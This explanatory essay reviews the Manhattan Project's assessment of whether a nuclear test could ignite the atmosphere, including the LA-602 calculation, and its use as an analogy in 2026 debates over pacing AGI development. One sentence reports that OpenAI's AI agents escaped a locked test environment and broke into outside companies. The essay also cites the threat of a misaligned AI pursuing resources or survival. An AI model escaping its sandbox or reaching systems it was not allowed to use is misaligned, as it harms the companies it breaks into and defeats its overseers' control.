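# The Los Alamos atmospheric-ignition assessment as a precedent for judging catastrophic risk in an AGI project

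## What was the fear of igniting the atmosphere, and why is it cited in debates about AGI?

In 1942 physicists planning an atomic bomb for the United States asked whether its heat could start a nuclear reaction that would spread through the air and kill everyone on Earth. They calculated that it could not, and the work went ahead. The US Army exploded the first bomb in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, in a test code-named Trinity. In 1946 three of the physicists set out the argument in a secret report, "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs", which historians usually cite by its number, LA-602.

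Very few scientists have had to judge whether their own work might end human life. The research group AI Impacts, in *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*, found only five cases. The earliest is the atomic bomb, and artificial intelligence (AI) is the one still growing. Unlike most engineers, the physicists of 1942 could not settle the question by experiment, because a bad result would have killed everyone. They had to rely on theory, and people who now argue about the dangers of AI disagree about how well the physicists did so.

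### Fission, fusion and the feared reaction

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, in which a neutron splits a heavy nucleus of uranium-235 or plutonium-239 into smaller parts that fly apart with great energy. The split also frees neutrons that can split more nuclei. When each fission causes more than one other, the chain reaction grows exponentially. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), notes that a useful explosion requires scaling up from a single split nucleus by more than 20 orders of magnitude. The fear of 1942 did not concern fission spreading into the air, because air contains no uranium or plutonium and the chain reaction can run only through the bomb's own fuel.

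The fear concerned fusion, in which light nuclei collide and regroup into more tightly bound ones, releasing energy. Nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, so at everyday temperatures they never come close enough to react. Particles move faster at higher temperatures, and in a hot enough gas some nuclei collide hard enough to overcome the repulsion, or tunnel through it as quantum mechanics allows, and fuse. The Sun shines by fusing hydrogen. Nitrogen is much harder to fuse because its nucleus has seven protons to hydrogen's one, so two nitrogen nuclei repel each other 49 times as strongly as two hydrogen nuclei would at the same distance.

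The physicists worried that a fission bomb might heat the air around it enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei. Each fusion would release energy, that energy would heat the next layer of air, and the reaction would travel through the whole atmosphere. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that the physicists also considered a reaction between nitrogen and the hydrogen in water vapour. Hot air radiates energy away, so either reaction would die out unless fusion supplied energy faster than the air lost it. LA-602 is largely a comparison of those two rates.

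The physicists used "atmospheric ignition" to mean a self-spreading nuclear fusion reaction in air. The word "ignition" is misleading because ordinary fire is a chemical reaction, in which atoms share or exchange electrons but their nuclei don't change. Fire releases on the order of one electronvolt per atom, whereas the fusion of two nitrogen nuclei could release up to 17.7 million electronvolts. Air can't burn in the ordinary sense, because oxygen lets other things burn but is not itself a fuel, and nitrogen absorbs heat when it combines with oxygen to make nitric oxide.

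### The Manhattan Project and the people who judged the danger

Ord describes the American bomb programme's first three years as a period under a badly run committee with few resources, when the government spent about $15 million. British results and determined lobbying by scientists then won Washington's support, and the government spent about $1.8 billion over the next three years on what was now the Manhattan Project. At its peak, the project employed roughly one in every thousand Americans. The Army commanded it, under General Leslie Groves, and civilian scientists did the research in laboratories across the country.

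Arthur Compton ran one of those laboratories, the Metallurgical Laboratory at the University of Chicago, which developed the reactors that would make plutonium. J. Robert Oppenheimer directed another, at Los Alamos, New Mexico, which designed and built the bombs. Edward Teller raised the fear of igniting the atmosphere in the summer of 1942, at a meeting of theorists in Berkeley, California, before Groves had taken command and before Los Alamos existed. Oppenheimer took the train east to put the problem to Compton, who was an authority on how light scatters off electrons and therefore on how very hot gas loses heat.

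Teller was a Hungarian physicist who had left Germany to escape the Nazis. In the 1930s he worked on the energy of stars and, with George Gamow, developed a method for calculating how fast nuclei fuse in a hot gas. He was also interested in the answer because he wanted to build a fusion bomb. Hans Bethe, another refugee, had explained in 1938 how stars burn hydrogen. He made the early estimates of the danger and later headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos. Emil Konopinski did much of the detailed calculation. In a 1991 interview quoted by the forum user undefined314, Bethe recalled that Teller had put Konopinski, "a very good calculator", on the problem. Wiescher and Langanke call Konopinski Teller's graduate student, but he had earned his doctorate at Michigan in 1934, before Teller reached the United States. Konopinski, Teller and a younger colleague, Cloyd Marvin, wrote LA-602.

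The few people who understood fusion well enough to see the danger also calculated how great it was, and all of them were working on the weapon.

### AGI, alignment and a halt

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. Alignment is the task of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. The AI catastrophe that most resembles atmospheric ignition is a failure of alignment in a system far more capable than its makers. As AI Impacts summarise the concern, such a system might cause human extinction by trying to acquire resources or survive.

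A state-backed AGI project is an effort to build AGI that a government directs or funds, alone or jointly with others. The Manhattan Project is the obvious model, because the state paid for the work, kept it secret and decided what to do with the product. A halt is an internationally agreed stop to developing more capable AI systems. It goes further than a slowdown, in which development continues more slowly.

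Both ideas were in the news in the summer of 2026. On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 people had signed it by the next day, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI. The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown or halt. OpenAI supported the effort in its own statement, which also placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future" (reproduced by the newsletter writer thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

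The signatories' reasoning was about rivalry. Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), compared their position to the prisoner's dilemma from game theory: everyone may be safer if all slow down together, but whoever slows down alone loses. A week before the statement appeared, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies.

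### Two readings of the same test

Seventy of the signatories added public comments, which the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied in *Pacing the Frontier*. Several made comparisons to nuclear physics. Leo Gao of OpenAI likened the point at which AI systems build better AI systems to a runaway chain reaction. Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, made a comparison about how people behave rather than how the technology might behave.

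Zhao thought that the American companies could coordinate with one another, perhaps easily, and saw an arms race with China as the larger threat. He cited the Manhattan Project as a precedent, saying that its members "thought they might ignite all of the oxygen in the atmosphere" and ran the test anyway. He feared that governments in a future race would also take "terribly excessive safety risks", and that this could destroy key infrastructure or broadly disempower humanity.

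Zhao mistakenly named oxygen. The physicists concentrated on nitrogen because oxygen nuclei are too stable to have worried them much. The mistake doesn't weaken the argument, which rests on the historical claims that the people in charge still believed in July 1945 that the test might kill everyone, and that they went ahead because they were in a race.

A critic who answered Zhao online in August 2026 disputes the first of these. The critic agrees that members of the project raised the alarm, but considers the well-known line in which Oppenheimer tells Groves that the chances are "near zero" dramatisation at best. The critic also rejects as false the claim that the physicists ran the test without knowing whether everyone would die, because they had already calculated that the reaction could not sustain itself and moved on. If so, Trinity is closer to an example of caution than of recklessness,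 since a military project at war took a remote danger seriously enough to work it out.

Bethe supported the critic's version for the rest of his life. In 1976 he wrote that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible", and he said much the same to an interviewer in 1991. Inside Science agrees with him in *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, saying that physicists already knew by the time of Trinity that the atmosphere could not ignite. The nuclear physicists Wiescher and Langanke are more guarded. Bethe's estimates indicated that the bomb would not reach a high enough temperature or pressure, but nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. Without that measurement, they write, ignition "could not be deemed impossible".

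Zhao's wording is hard to defend because nothing in this evidence suggests that Bethe or Konopinski approached the test expecting a real chance of igniting the air. But the critic's word "false" is safer than Bethe's "impossible", since a person can have good grounds for confidence and still lack a measurement that would strengthen those grounds.

### What the disagreement turns on

Part of the disagreement is about what the physicists knew and when. LA-602 is the fullest statement of the argument, but it dates from 1946, the year after the test, so it cannot by itself show what they had established by July 1945. Both sides can also find support in its wording. In the abstract, which Inside Science quotes, Konopinski and his colleagues write first that no self-spreading chain of reactions "is likely to be started" and a few sentences later that such a chain is "impossible". The missing measurement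 may matter less than it seems, because a physicist who lacks a number can use the worst plausible value and check whether the conclusion still holds. Konopinski and his colleagues did this, but how much confidence it justified depends on whether their worst case was really the worst.

AI Impacts conclude that a fairly small number of scientists and officials probably made the judgement, and that secrecy kept the public from hearing of the danger until many years later. Most of the few people who could check the calculation worked for the project. An honest error would therefore have had few chances to come to light, though this does not mean their answer was wrong.

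They were also working during a war. The Americans believed that they were racing Germany, and Ord describes a strict timetable under which the bombs had to be ready before the fighting ended. Compton later told the novelist Pearl Buck that it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. Nobody had to act on that principle, because the calculation came out in the project's favour. On this point, Zhao's argument is stronger than his history. Even if the critic is right about every date, the episode doesn't show what Groves or Oppenheimer would have done if the result had been unfavourable or unclear.

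Whether any of this carries over to AGI depends on how closely AGI resembles the bomb. In 2022, Ord advised treating the history of the bomb as another traveller's account of "a nearby land", not as a map. The differences he listed included that the world was not on the brink of total war and that companies, more than rival national programmes, might build the new technologies, so he hoped there would be no arms race of the same kind. Four years later, an arms race is what Zhao fears most, and this difference looks smaller. The difference in how well the risks can be calculated has not shrunk. The physicists of 1942 could write down the reaction they feared and compare the energy it would gain with the energy it would lose, while AI researchers, as AI Impacts points out, have no agreed method for calculating the risk of extinction.

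## What did the scientists do about it between 1942 and 1946?

Much of the story comes from interviews and memoirs produced between eleven and fifty-three years after Trinity. A few papers from the 1940s establish some of the dates, including letters by Oppenheimer, Compton and Teller, a list of questions Oppenheimer jotted down in 1943, and LA-602 itself. None of the papers from before July 1945 gives the calculation that resolved the question. We can therefore be fairly sure of the order of events, but not of what the scientists' argument was before 1946.

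### Berkeley and Michigan, summer 1942

Teller's question grew out of a plan for a fusion weapon. In the autumn of 1941 Enrico Fermi, the Italian physicist who built the first nuclear reactor a year later, suggested to Teller that a fission bomb might create enough heat and pressure to start fusion. Chadwick and Reed (2024), in *Introduction to Special Issue on the Early History of Nuclear Fusion*, take that date from Teller's memoirs and note that Compton placed Fermi's first discussions of the idea in 1939. The theorists who met at Berkeley in 1942 had in mind a simple design in which an atomic bomb would explode beside a large vessel of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and its heat would make the deuterium fuse.

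Bethe described what happened next in his 1991 interview, which the science writer John Horgan prints word for word in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. The group had perhaps eight physicists. One day Teller came into the office and asked what an atomic bomb would do to the air. He said two nitrogen nuclei might collide, become oxygen and carbon, and release a lot of energy. "And that caused great excitement," Bethe recalled.

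Bethe also said that in 1942 the group thought liquid deuterium might be very easy to ignite. This helps to explain the excitement, because it gave them some reason to wonder about nitrogen. They later found that an atomic bomb has great difficulty igniting deuterium, whose nuclei repel each other far less strongly than nitrogen nuclei do. Bethe didn't say when they found this out, so it's unclear how much it reassured them before Trinity.

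Oppenheimer's letters confirm that the meeting took place that summer. On 25 July 1942 he wrote to John Manley, a physicist at the University of Chicago, asking for urgent measurements of how readily tritium, a still heavier form of hydrogen, reacts with deuterium and lithium. Konopinski had just told Oppenheimer why tritium might matter. Oppenheimer wanted as few people as possible to know about this interest and called it "secret squared". In the passage that Chadwick and Reed print, he asks for measurements on possible bomb fuels but not on nitrogen. In the 1950s, physicists made the first measurements of how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

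On 20 August Oppenheimer summarised the meeting in a "Memorandum on Nuclear Reactions", which Chadwick and Reed think he sent to the leaders of the bomb programme. It might show how the group answered Teller, but it was still secret in 2024.

Oppenheimer travelled to a lake in Michigan to see Compton, who was on holiday there with his family. Compton's 1956 memoir, *Atomic Quest*, gives the fullest account. Bethe also remembered the trip, but he had already argued in print about Compton's version before his interviews, so his memory is not independent support for the details.

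Philip Ball, in Nautilus, says Oppenheimer made the visit from Los Alamos in July 1943. Wiescher and Langanke say he made it from Berkeley in the summer of 1942, and the surviving papers support their account. On 18 September 1942 Compton wrote about "Oppenheimer's new result", meaning the fusion bomb, to James Conant, a chemist who helped oversee the bomb programme for the government. Chadwick and Reed think the letter's awed tone probably came from Compton's talk with Oppenheimer about igniting the atmosphere. In the same letter Compton asked permission to consult Fermi and the physicists Eugene Wigner and Samuel Allison, whom he considered more "practical" than the Berkeley theorists. His superiors refused at first but later agreed.

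Compton described the conversation as if Oppenheimer had come to tell him that light nuclei can fuse, which physicists had known for years. Ball supposes that Compton meant the realisation that fusion could power a bomb.

It's also unclear what the two men decided. According to Ball, they felt they had to continue because Germany might be building the same weapon, and they would try to estimate the risk as they went. Wiescher and Langanke, citing Compton's memoir, report that he and Oppenheimer thought further experiments were needed to confirm that the air would not ignite. Both accounts may be true, but only in the second did the men doubt that theory alone could settle the question. A numerical limit on the acceptable risk first appears in a 1959 magazine article based on an interview with Compton.

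Some relevant experiments may have followed. In *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics*, Wiescher reports that after 1942 physicists at the University of Notre Dame secretly ran an 8-million-volt accelerator for the Manhattan Project to study the effects of radiation. He writes that their results confirmed Compton's estimates of how a fireball loses energy. The original results were secret, so he had to piece some of this together from later publications, and the connection with the ignition question is hard to check. If he is right, by 1945 the physicists had measurements to support their figures for energy loss, but still none for nitrogen fusion.

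### Bethe's objection and Konopinski's calculation

Bethe said he had dealt with the problem by the time Oppenheimer came back. "I didn't believe it from the first minute," he said in a 1982 interview that Ball quotes, adding that in Oppenheimer's place he wouldn't have bothered to go to Michigan. He said he had found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations, and that a runaway reaction was extremely unlikely. Ball doesn't list the assumptions.

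Bethe gave Horgan a little more detail in 1991. He said he had looked at "whether two nitrogen nuclei could penetrate each other", meaning whether they could overcome their electrical repulsion, and had found it "just incredibly unlikely". He said Teller was quickly convinced, and so was Oppenheimer when he returned.

If Bethe remembered this correctly, his argument in 1942 differed from the main argument of LA-602. He argued that too few nitrogen nuclei would fuse at the temperatures a bomb could produce, so he needed an estimate of how hot the air would get. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller didn't need that estimate for their main argument in 1946, because they assumed that nitrogen fuses very readily and still found a net loss of energy at every temperature.

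Bethe's account warrants care because he was describing a few days' work about forty and forty-nine years later, after a public quarrel with people who thought the danger had been real. He also misdated Compton's press interview, telling Horgan it happened in about 1947 or 1948 when it took place in 1959.

But a late memory can be accurate. Chadwick and Reed give an example from the same Berkeley meeting, where Konopinski made a suggestion about tritium. His account of it in 1986 was more accurate than Teller's in 1955. Teller called the suggestion a "mere guess", but Konopinski told an interviewer that he had known of experimental work from before the war. Chadwick at first thought Konopinski was mistaken, because the earliest known measurement of the reaction dated from 1943. Chadwick's colleague Mark Paris then searched the old journals and found a forgotten 1938 paper in which Arthur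 Ruhlig of the University of Michigan reported signs of the reaction.

Alan Carr of Los Alamos National Laboratory also agrees with the main points of Bethe's story. In *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn*, Carr (2021) writes that Teller raised the possibility of atmospheric ignition in 1942 and that Bethe, and later Konopinski, demonstrated that it could not happen.

The papers of the next two years contain few traces of the question. In March 1943, as workers were building Los Alamos, Oppenheimer listed on the back of a letter what the new laboratory would have to find out. One entry in the list, which Carr reproduces, reads, "What are the chances of initiating thermonuclear reactions? What would this do?" In the same entry he goes on to ask about development problems and the time needed, which suggests that he was thinking of a fusion bomb, though he may have meant igniting the air.

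Bethe told Horgan that after Teller gave Konopinski the problem at Los Alamos, Konopinski and a colleague wrote "one or two very good papers" about it. The colleague's name is inaudible on the tape. LA-602 must be one of the papers. The other may be a report that Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote in 1943. References list it as LA-001, but no historian seems to have quoted it. The number is also suspiciously close to LA-1, the number of the *Los Alamos Primer*, so the references may contain a mistake. If the report exists and someone finds it, it could show what the physicists had established two years before the test.

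Bethe recalled that Los Alamos had to concentrate on the fission bomb after 1943 and treat everything else as low priority. But a small group under Teller kept working on fusion throughout the war, and the ignition problem called for the same kind of calculation. That may explain why a laboratory short of time gave the problem to a good theorist. The Manhattan Project's official history also links ignition to the fusion work.

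Compton, the senior scientist who first heard the warning, may never have seen the detailed answer to it. Bethe said the worry stayed in Compton's mind because Compton hadn't seen Bethe's calculations, let alone Konopinski's, which Bethe considered much better. But Bethe could hardly have known everything Compton read.

### The last weeks before Trinity

By July 1945 people at the test site were joking about the danger. In the final hours Fermi offered to take bets on whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere and, if so, whether it would destroy only New Mexico or the whole world. Bethe told Horgan that Fermi didn't believe in the danger and was trying to relieve the tension. Carr writes that Groves was annoyed at first but decided afterwards that the talk had "served to smooth down the frayed nerves".

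In those weeks, many of the scientists feared that the bomb would fail, and the documented worries were about this rather than atmospheric ignition. Bethe had helped to design the initiator, which supplies the first neutrons, and at the test he thought only about that. On 14 July the laboratory set off a full-size copy of the bomb without its plutonium, and the first results suggested that the real one might not work. George Kistiakowsky, who led the explosives division, then bet Oppenheimer a month's salary against ten dollars that it would.

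Radioactive fallout was the main public safety concern. The Army stationed 144 soldiers with 140 vehicles nearby in case they had to evacuate local people. Carr's account of the preparations mentions atmospheric ignition only as an early idea that Bethe and Konopinski had ruled out and in connection with Fermi's bets.

Conant watched from the base camp, about ten miles from the bomb. He had expected a quick flash, but the light filled the sky and seemed to last for seconds. He wrote that his "instantaneous reaction" was that something had gone wrong and that the atmosphere had ignited, a danger "once discussed as a possibility and jokingly referred to a few minutes earlier". His account shows that someone near the top of the programme could think of the danger in a moment of shock, but not that he had expected it beforehand. Bethe, who had worked on the problem, told Horgan that ignition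 never occurred to him at the test.

A recollection by the mathematician Richard Hamming suggests that work on the problem was still going on shortly before the test. Hamming went to Los Alamos in 1945 and took charge of the IBM calculating machines (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, *Richard Hamming*). He recalled that a man asked him to check some arithmetic (Hamming, 1998). He agreed, intending to pass it to a subordinate, and then asked what it was. The man said it was "the probability that the test bomb will ignite the whole atmosphere", and Hamming decided to check it himself.

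The story is plausible because Hamming's job made him a natural person to ask to check calculations. If it is true, someone at Los Alamos still thought the figures worth checking in the summer of 1945. But Hamming published the story 53 years later and didn't name the man. The word "probability" is also puzzling, because LA-602 gives a safety factor (the rate at which hot air loses energy divided by the rate at which it gains it) rather than a probability of ignition. Either somebody was estimating the odds by an otherwise unknown method, or Hamming or his visitor used the word loosely.

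### Teller's letter and the date of LA-602

On 31 October 1945, three and a half months after the first test, Teller wrote to Fermi to answer likely questions about the "Super", the fusion bomb he wanted to build. One was whether it might ignite the atmosphere. He wrote that careful calculations had shown "not the remotest possibility" of this. He added that in his opinion the risks had been greater at the first test, "because our conclusions were based at that time on longer extrapolations from known facts".

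This letter is better evidence than any later interview that the physicists had reached a conclusion before Trinity. It also shows that one of them thought the grounds for that conclusion were weaker in July than in October. Before the July test, nobody had observed what an atomic explosion does to the air around it. By October there had been three, at Trinity, Hiroshima and Nagasaki, so the physicists had to infer less from theory.

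Teller did have a motive for the comparison, because he was arguing for the Super, which looked safer if the test that had already gone well looked riskier. He was also less cautious in the letter than he and his two co-authors were the next year in LA-602. He told Fermi that the energy in a Super would be no more concentrated than in an atomic bomb. LA-602 says that a deuterium bomb might be more dangerous than a fission bomb, because less of its energy would go into radiation, but then gives reasons why the reaction would still die out.

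LA-602 dates from 1946, after the Trinity test, though press accounts sometimes treat it as the calculation that allowed the test to go ahead. Hackaday's *Why Nuclear Bombs Can't Set the World on Fire* (2023) places the report about six months before the test, which is too early by more than a year. The numbering of Los Alamos reports supports the 1946 date. Among the reports that Chadwick and Reed cite, LA-301 is from 1945, while LA-553 and LA-582, whose numbers are closer to 602, are from 1946.

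IFPAN, a physics institute in Warsaw, lists the report under April 1946, while some historians date it 14 August 1946. One date may be when the authors finished it and the other when the laboratory issued it, but that is a guess.

The month matters because of Operation Crossroads, the US nuclear tests in the Pacific in the summer of 1946. The plans included an underwater explosion. Percy Bridgman, a Nobel Prize-winning high-pressure physicist, wrote to Bethe that it might start a fusion reaction in the sea, and Los Alamos forwarded his letter to Groves on 13 March. If Konopinski and his colleagues wrote LA-602 in April, they may have been responding to worries like Bridgman's before the tests went ahead. By 14 August the tests were over. No known document connects the letter with the report.

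On 15 March 1946, Bethe published an article on the question, "Can Air or Water Be Exploded?", in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The magazine's readers could therefore have known of the question long before the popular articles of 1959. LA-602 itself stayed secret until 1973, according to Ball, or 1979, according to Wiescher and Langanke.

### The argument available in July 1945

The official technical history doesn't settle which argument the physicists relied on when they went ahead with Trinity. Its author, the philosopher David Hawkins, wrote that energy loss would exceed energy production "by a reasonable factor" at any temperature. That is the main argument of LA-602. But Hawkins wrote this in 1947, so he may have been summarising the report rather than what people knew at the time of the test.

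Konopinski could have worked out most of the argument by 1943. The method for calculating fusion rates dated from 1938, and physicists already understood how hot electrons radiate energy. LA-602 counts an extra margin of safety because electrons in a large enough volume of hot air would also lose energy to light by colliding with it. The physicists may not have worked out this margin before the Trinity test, since Henry Hurwitz was still writing reports at Los Alamos on the exchange of energy between electrons and radiation in 1945 and 1946, but the main comparison didn't depend on it.

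The uncertainty about the main comparison matters more. If Konopinski had already shown that air loses energy faster than even very reactive nitrogen could supply it, then the physicists had nearly the same assurance in July 1945 as readers of LA-602 had a year later. If they had only Bethe's argument that nitrogen nuclei would hardly ever fuse at the temperatures a bomb could reach, they also had to be right about those temperatures, and nobody had yet exploded a bomb. Teller's remark about "longer extrapolations" makes more sense if they were relying on Bethe's argument, but it is weak evidence because it is one sentence in a letter he wrote to promote a different weapon.

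## How does the calculation in LA-602 work, and has it held up?

For most of LA-602, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller looked for an ignition point, a temperature at which air would gain energy from fusion as fast as it lost it by radiation. A bomb that heated a large enough region past that point could start a reaction that spread. Without such a point, any reaction would die out however hot the bomb made the air.

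The three physicists expressed temperature in millions of electronvolts (MeV), the unit they also used for the energy of a single nucleus. One MeV is about 11.6 billion degrees. The most important temperature in LA-602 is 10 MeV, or roughly 116 billion degrees, several thousand times hotter than the centre of the Sun.

### The worst case for nitrogen

Most of the atmosphere is nitrogen-14, which is less stable than the other main nuclei in air. Two nitrogen nuclei can react in several ways. They release the most energy when they merge into a single silicon nucleus, but this is rare, and the energy leaves as gamma rays, which don't heat the air nearby. Usually the merged nucleus emits a smaller particle. The most energetic reaction of this kind produces a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus), and Konopinski and his colleagues put its yield at 17.7 MeV. They assumed every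 fusion released this much, although they knew many would release less.

They also needed to know how often nitrogen nuclei fuse when they meet. Physicists express this as a cross section, the effective target area that one nucleus presents to another, measured in barns (1 barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres). Nobody had measured the cross section for nitrogen, so the three physicists used the geometric one, about 2 barns, which amounts to assuming that two nuclei fuse whenever they touch.

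LA-602 does the calculation in two versions. In the more extreme one, the cross section is 2 barns at all energies, as if the nuclei did not repel each other. In the other, it reaches 2 barns only when the nuclei collide with enough energy to overcome their electrical repulsion, which takes between 8 and 9 MeV. At lower energies the nuclei have to tunnel through this barrier, so LA-602 multiplies the 2 barns by the probability of tunnelling, using George Gamow's formula.

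The two versions give very different answers in cooler air. At ten million degrees, Gamow's formula makes nitrogen fusion more than 100 orders of magnitude slower than the extreme version does. This is why Bethe called it "incredibly unlikely" for two nitrogen nuclei to penetrate each other. At 10 MeV most collisions have enough energy to overcome the barrier, so the two versions give nearly the same answer.

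Konopinski and his colleagues also considered hydrogen, because a large explosion over the sea could fill the air with steam. They expected the geometric cross section for a hydrogen nucleus striking nitrogen to be about 1 barn, and concluded that such collisions could not add much to the energy they had already attributed to nitrogen. They concluded the same about the particles released by nitrogen fusion, which might react with more nitrogen. In experiments that fired neutrons and alpha particles at nitrogen, the measured cross section peaked at only about an eighth of a barn.

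### Energy gained and energy lost

The rate at which fusion heats the air follows from these assumptions. For each nitrogen nucleus it is

gain = ½ × N × σ × v × Q

where N is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre of air (about 4 × 10¹⁹), σ is the cross section, v is the average speed at which two nuclei approach each other, and Q is the energy per fusion. The half is there because each fusion uses up two nuclei.

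At 10 MeV the nuclei approach each other at about 6 percent of the speed of light. A nitrogen nucleus would then last about seven millionths of a second before it fused, and the air would gain about 1.3 million MeV per second for each nucleus. In the extreme version only the speed changes with temperature, so the rate of energy gain rises as the square root of the temperature, and air at 2.5 MeV would gain energy half as fast as at 10 MeV.

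The loss is harder to work out because the energy passes through several steps. Fusion releases it as the motion of fast nuclei, which share it with other nuclei in collisions. The nuclei then pass some of it to electrons, which radiate it as X-rays when they swerve past nuclei. This radiation is called bremsstrahlung, German for "braking radiation". Air at these temperatures is very transparent to X-rays, so the energy escapes.

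The electrons stay much cooler than the nuclei. A nitrogen nucleus weighs about 25,000 times as much as an electron, so it loses only a tiny part of its energy when they collide. The electrons warm up until they radiate energy as fast as they receive it. When the nuclei are at 10 MeV, the electrons settle at a few tenths of an MeV.

This lag between nuclei and electrons makes ignition easier, because air radiates less when its electrons are cool. Konopinski and his colleagues solved for the two temperatures separately. Using a single temperature for both would have given a much larger radiation loss and a wider margin of safety.

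The safety factor is the energy loss divided by the gain, and it has to stay above 1 for the reaction to die out. In the version with Gamow's formula, the factor is enormous in cooler air but falls as the temperature rises and more nuclei get past the barrier. Wiescher quotes the three physicists calling this fall a "disquieting feature" of the result. Just beyond 10 MeV, each nucleus would lose a little over 2 million MeV per second and gain about 1.3 million, so the factor is only about 1.6.

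The safety factor of 1.6 compares the expected energy loss with a gain the physicists deliberately set too high. It would be low for a bridge, where engineers usually compare the expected load with the expected strength. For the factor to fall to 1 here, the true loss would have to be nearly 40 percent smaller than calculated, and nitrogen nuclei would have to fuse every time they touched, releasing 17.7 MeV each time.

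### If the radiation can't get out

The calculation relies on radiation escaping from the hot air, but the fireball of a real bomb can trap its heat, which might seem to remove the main source of energy loss. Wiescher and Langanke reproduce a photograph of the Trinity fireball 16 milliseconds after the explosion, when it was opaque.

Konopinski and his colleagues wrote in one sentence of their introduction that even if the heated air kept its radiation, fusion would produce far too little energy to fill the space with radiation at the necessary temperature.

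If every nitrogen nucleus in a cubic centimetre of air fused and released 17.7 MeV per reaction, the total would be about 57 million joules. The energy of trapped radiation rises as the fourth power of its temperature, so filling that cubic centimetre with radiation as hot as the electrons in the 10 MeV case would take several billion times as much energy as all the nitrogen could supply.

The same 57 million joules could heat the air and its trapped radiation to only about 16 million degrees, close to the temperature at the centre of the Sun. Nitrogen nuclei almost never fuse at that temperature, so the reaction would stop long before using up the nitrogen. Air therefore cannot ignite by trapping its radiation. A reaction could spread only if the nuclei were far hotter than the radiation around them, and the three physicists calculated the safety factor for that case.

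### Heating enough air

A bomb would have to heat a large enough region of air to 10 MeV, not just a single point. The alpha particles from each fusion travel some distance before losing their energy, and if the hot region is too small, they carry that energy out into cold air. Konopinski and his colleagues put this distance at 57 metres, so the heated sphere would need a radius of at least 57 metres.

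Such a sphere has a volume of about 780,000 cubic metres and contains about 4 × 10³¹ nuclei. A particle in a hot gas has an average energy of one and a half times the temperature, so each nucleus needs 15 MeV and all of them together need 6 × 10³² MeV. Heating the sphere's electrons as well, of which there are about 3 × 10³², raises the total to about 7.5 × 10³² MeV.

Fission releases about 5 × 10²⁶ MeV per kilogram of uranium or plutonium. Dividing the required energy by that figure gives 1.5 million kilograms, so a bomb would have to split every nucleus in 1,500 tonnes of material and put all the energy into the air. Trinity released the energy of about 20,000 tons of TNT, or 5.2 × 10²⁶ MeV, which is about what one kilogram yields when all of it fissions, so it fell short by a factor of about 1.5 million.

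Even this overstates how much a bomb would heat the air. Konopinski and his colleagues thought that at most 1 percent of a fission bomb's energy would be available to heat the air in this way, because most of it goes into radiation. On that assumption, the bomb would need 150,000 tonnes of material, and Trinity was about 150 million times too weak. That much uranium would occupy about 8,000 cubic metres, which is consistent with the LA-602 abstract, quoted by Inside Science, that puts the required bomb's volume at more than 1,000 cubic metres.

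The three physicists also considered the reaction that Bethe remembered Teller describing in 1942, in which two nitrogen nuclei become carbon and oxygen. Carbon and oxygen nuclei have more charge than alpha particles and stop sooner, so a sphere 7 metres in radius would be large enough. The table compares the two cases at 10 MeV. The second is scaled from the first by volume and by energy per fusion.

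| | Magnesium and an alpha particle | Carbon and oxygen |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per fusion | 17.7 MeV | about 10.5 MeV |
| Radius of air to heat | 57 m | 7 m |
| Nuclei in the sphere | 4 × 10³¹ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| Energy needed | 7.5 × 10³² MeV | 1.4 × 10³⁰ MeV |
| Material to fission completely | 1,500 tonnes | 2.8 tonnes |
| Equivalent explosion | 29,000 megatons | 53 megatons |
| Safety factor | about 1.6 | about 2.7 |

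Trinity was also too weak for the smaller sphere, by a factor of nearly 3,000 even if none of its energy had been wasted. But the 53 megatons required is close to the yield of the largest bomb ever exploded, the Soviet Union's 50-megaton "Tsar Bomba" of 1961. The heating argument was therefore overwhelming for the bombs of 1945 but much weaker for those Teller hoped to build. A deuterium bomb also puts less of its energy into radiation, so the 1 percent limit would not apply to it in the same way.

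In practice, a large bomb spreads its energy through far more than 7 metres of air and heats it much less. Wiescher and Langanke report that the air reaches only a few million degrees. If a bomb could heat the small sphere to 10 MeV, the air would still lose energy 2.7 times as fast as it gained it. For very large bombs, the safety of the atmosphere depended more on this balance, and therefore on the unmeasured nitrogen cross section.

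The heating argument is even weaker under water. In a denser material the fast nuclei stop sooner, and the number of nuclei a bomb has to heat falls as the square of the density. Water has several hundred times as many oxygen nuclei per unit volume as air has nuclei of any kind, so by this estimate the energy needed falls by a factor of several hundred thousand. This may be why Wiescher and Langanke write that underwater tests reduced the estimated safety margin more than larger bombs in the air did.

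Density has little effect on the balance between gain and loss, because fusion and bremsstrahlung both depend on how often particles meet. The sea is safe because, as Wiescher explains, hydrogen and oxygen fuse extremely rarely and release little energy when they do. Two oxygen nuclei repel each other even more strongly than two nitrogen nuclei.

### The inverse Compton effect

In a large mass of hot air, the electrons also lose energy through the inverse Compton effect. When an X-ray strikes a cold electron, it usually gives the electron some of its energy, as Arthur Compton discovered in the 1920s. When the electron is very hot, the X-ray gains energy from it instead. The nuclei then transfer more energy to the electrons.

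Cooling by X-ray collisions with electrons makes no difference in a small fireball, because the X-rays escape before they hit anything. In fully ionized air, an X-ray of modest energy travels about 40 metres between collisions with electrons. A sphere 57 metres in radius is larger than that, so if a bomb heated enough air to keep the alpha particles in, many of the X-rays would also collide with electrons on their way out and cool the air further.

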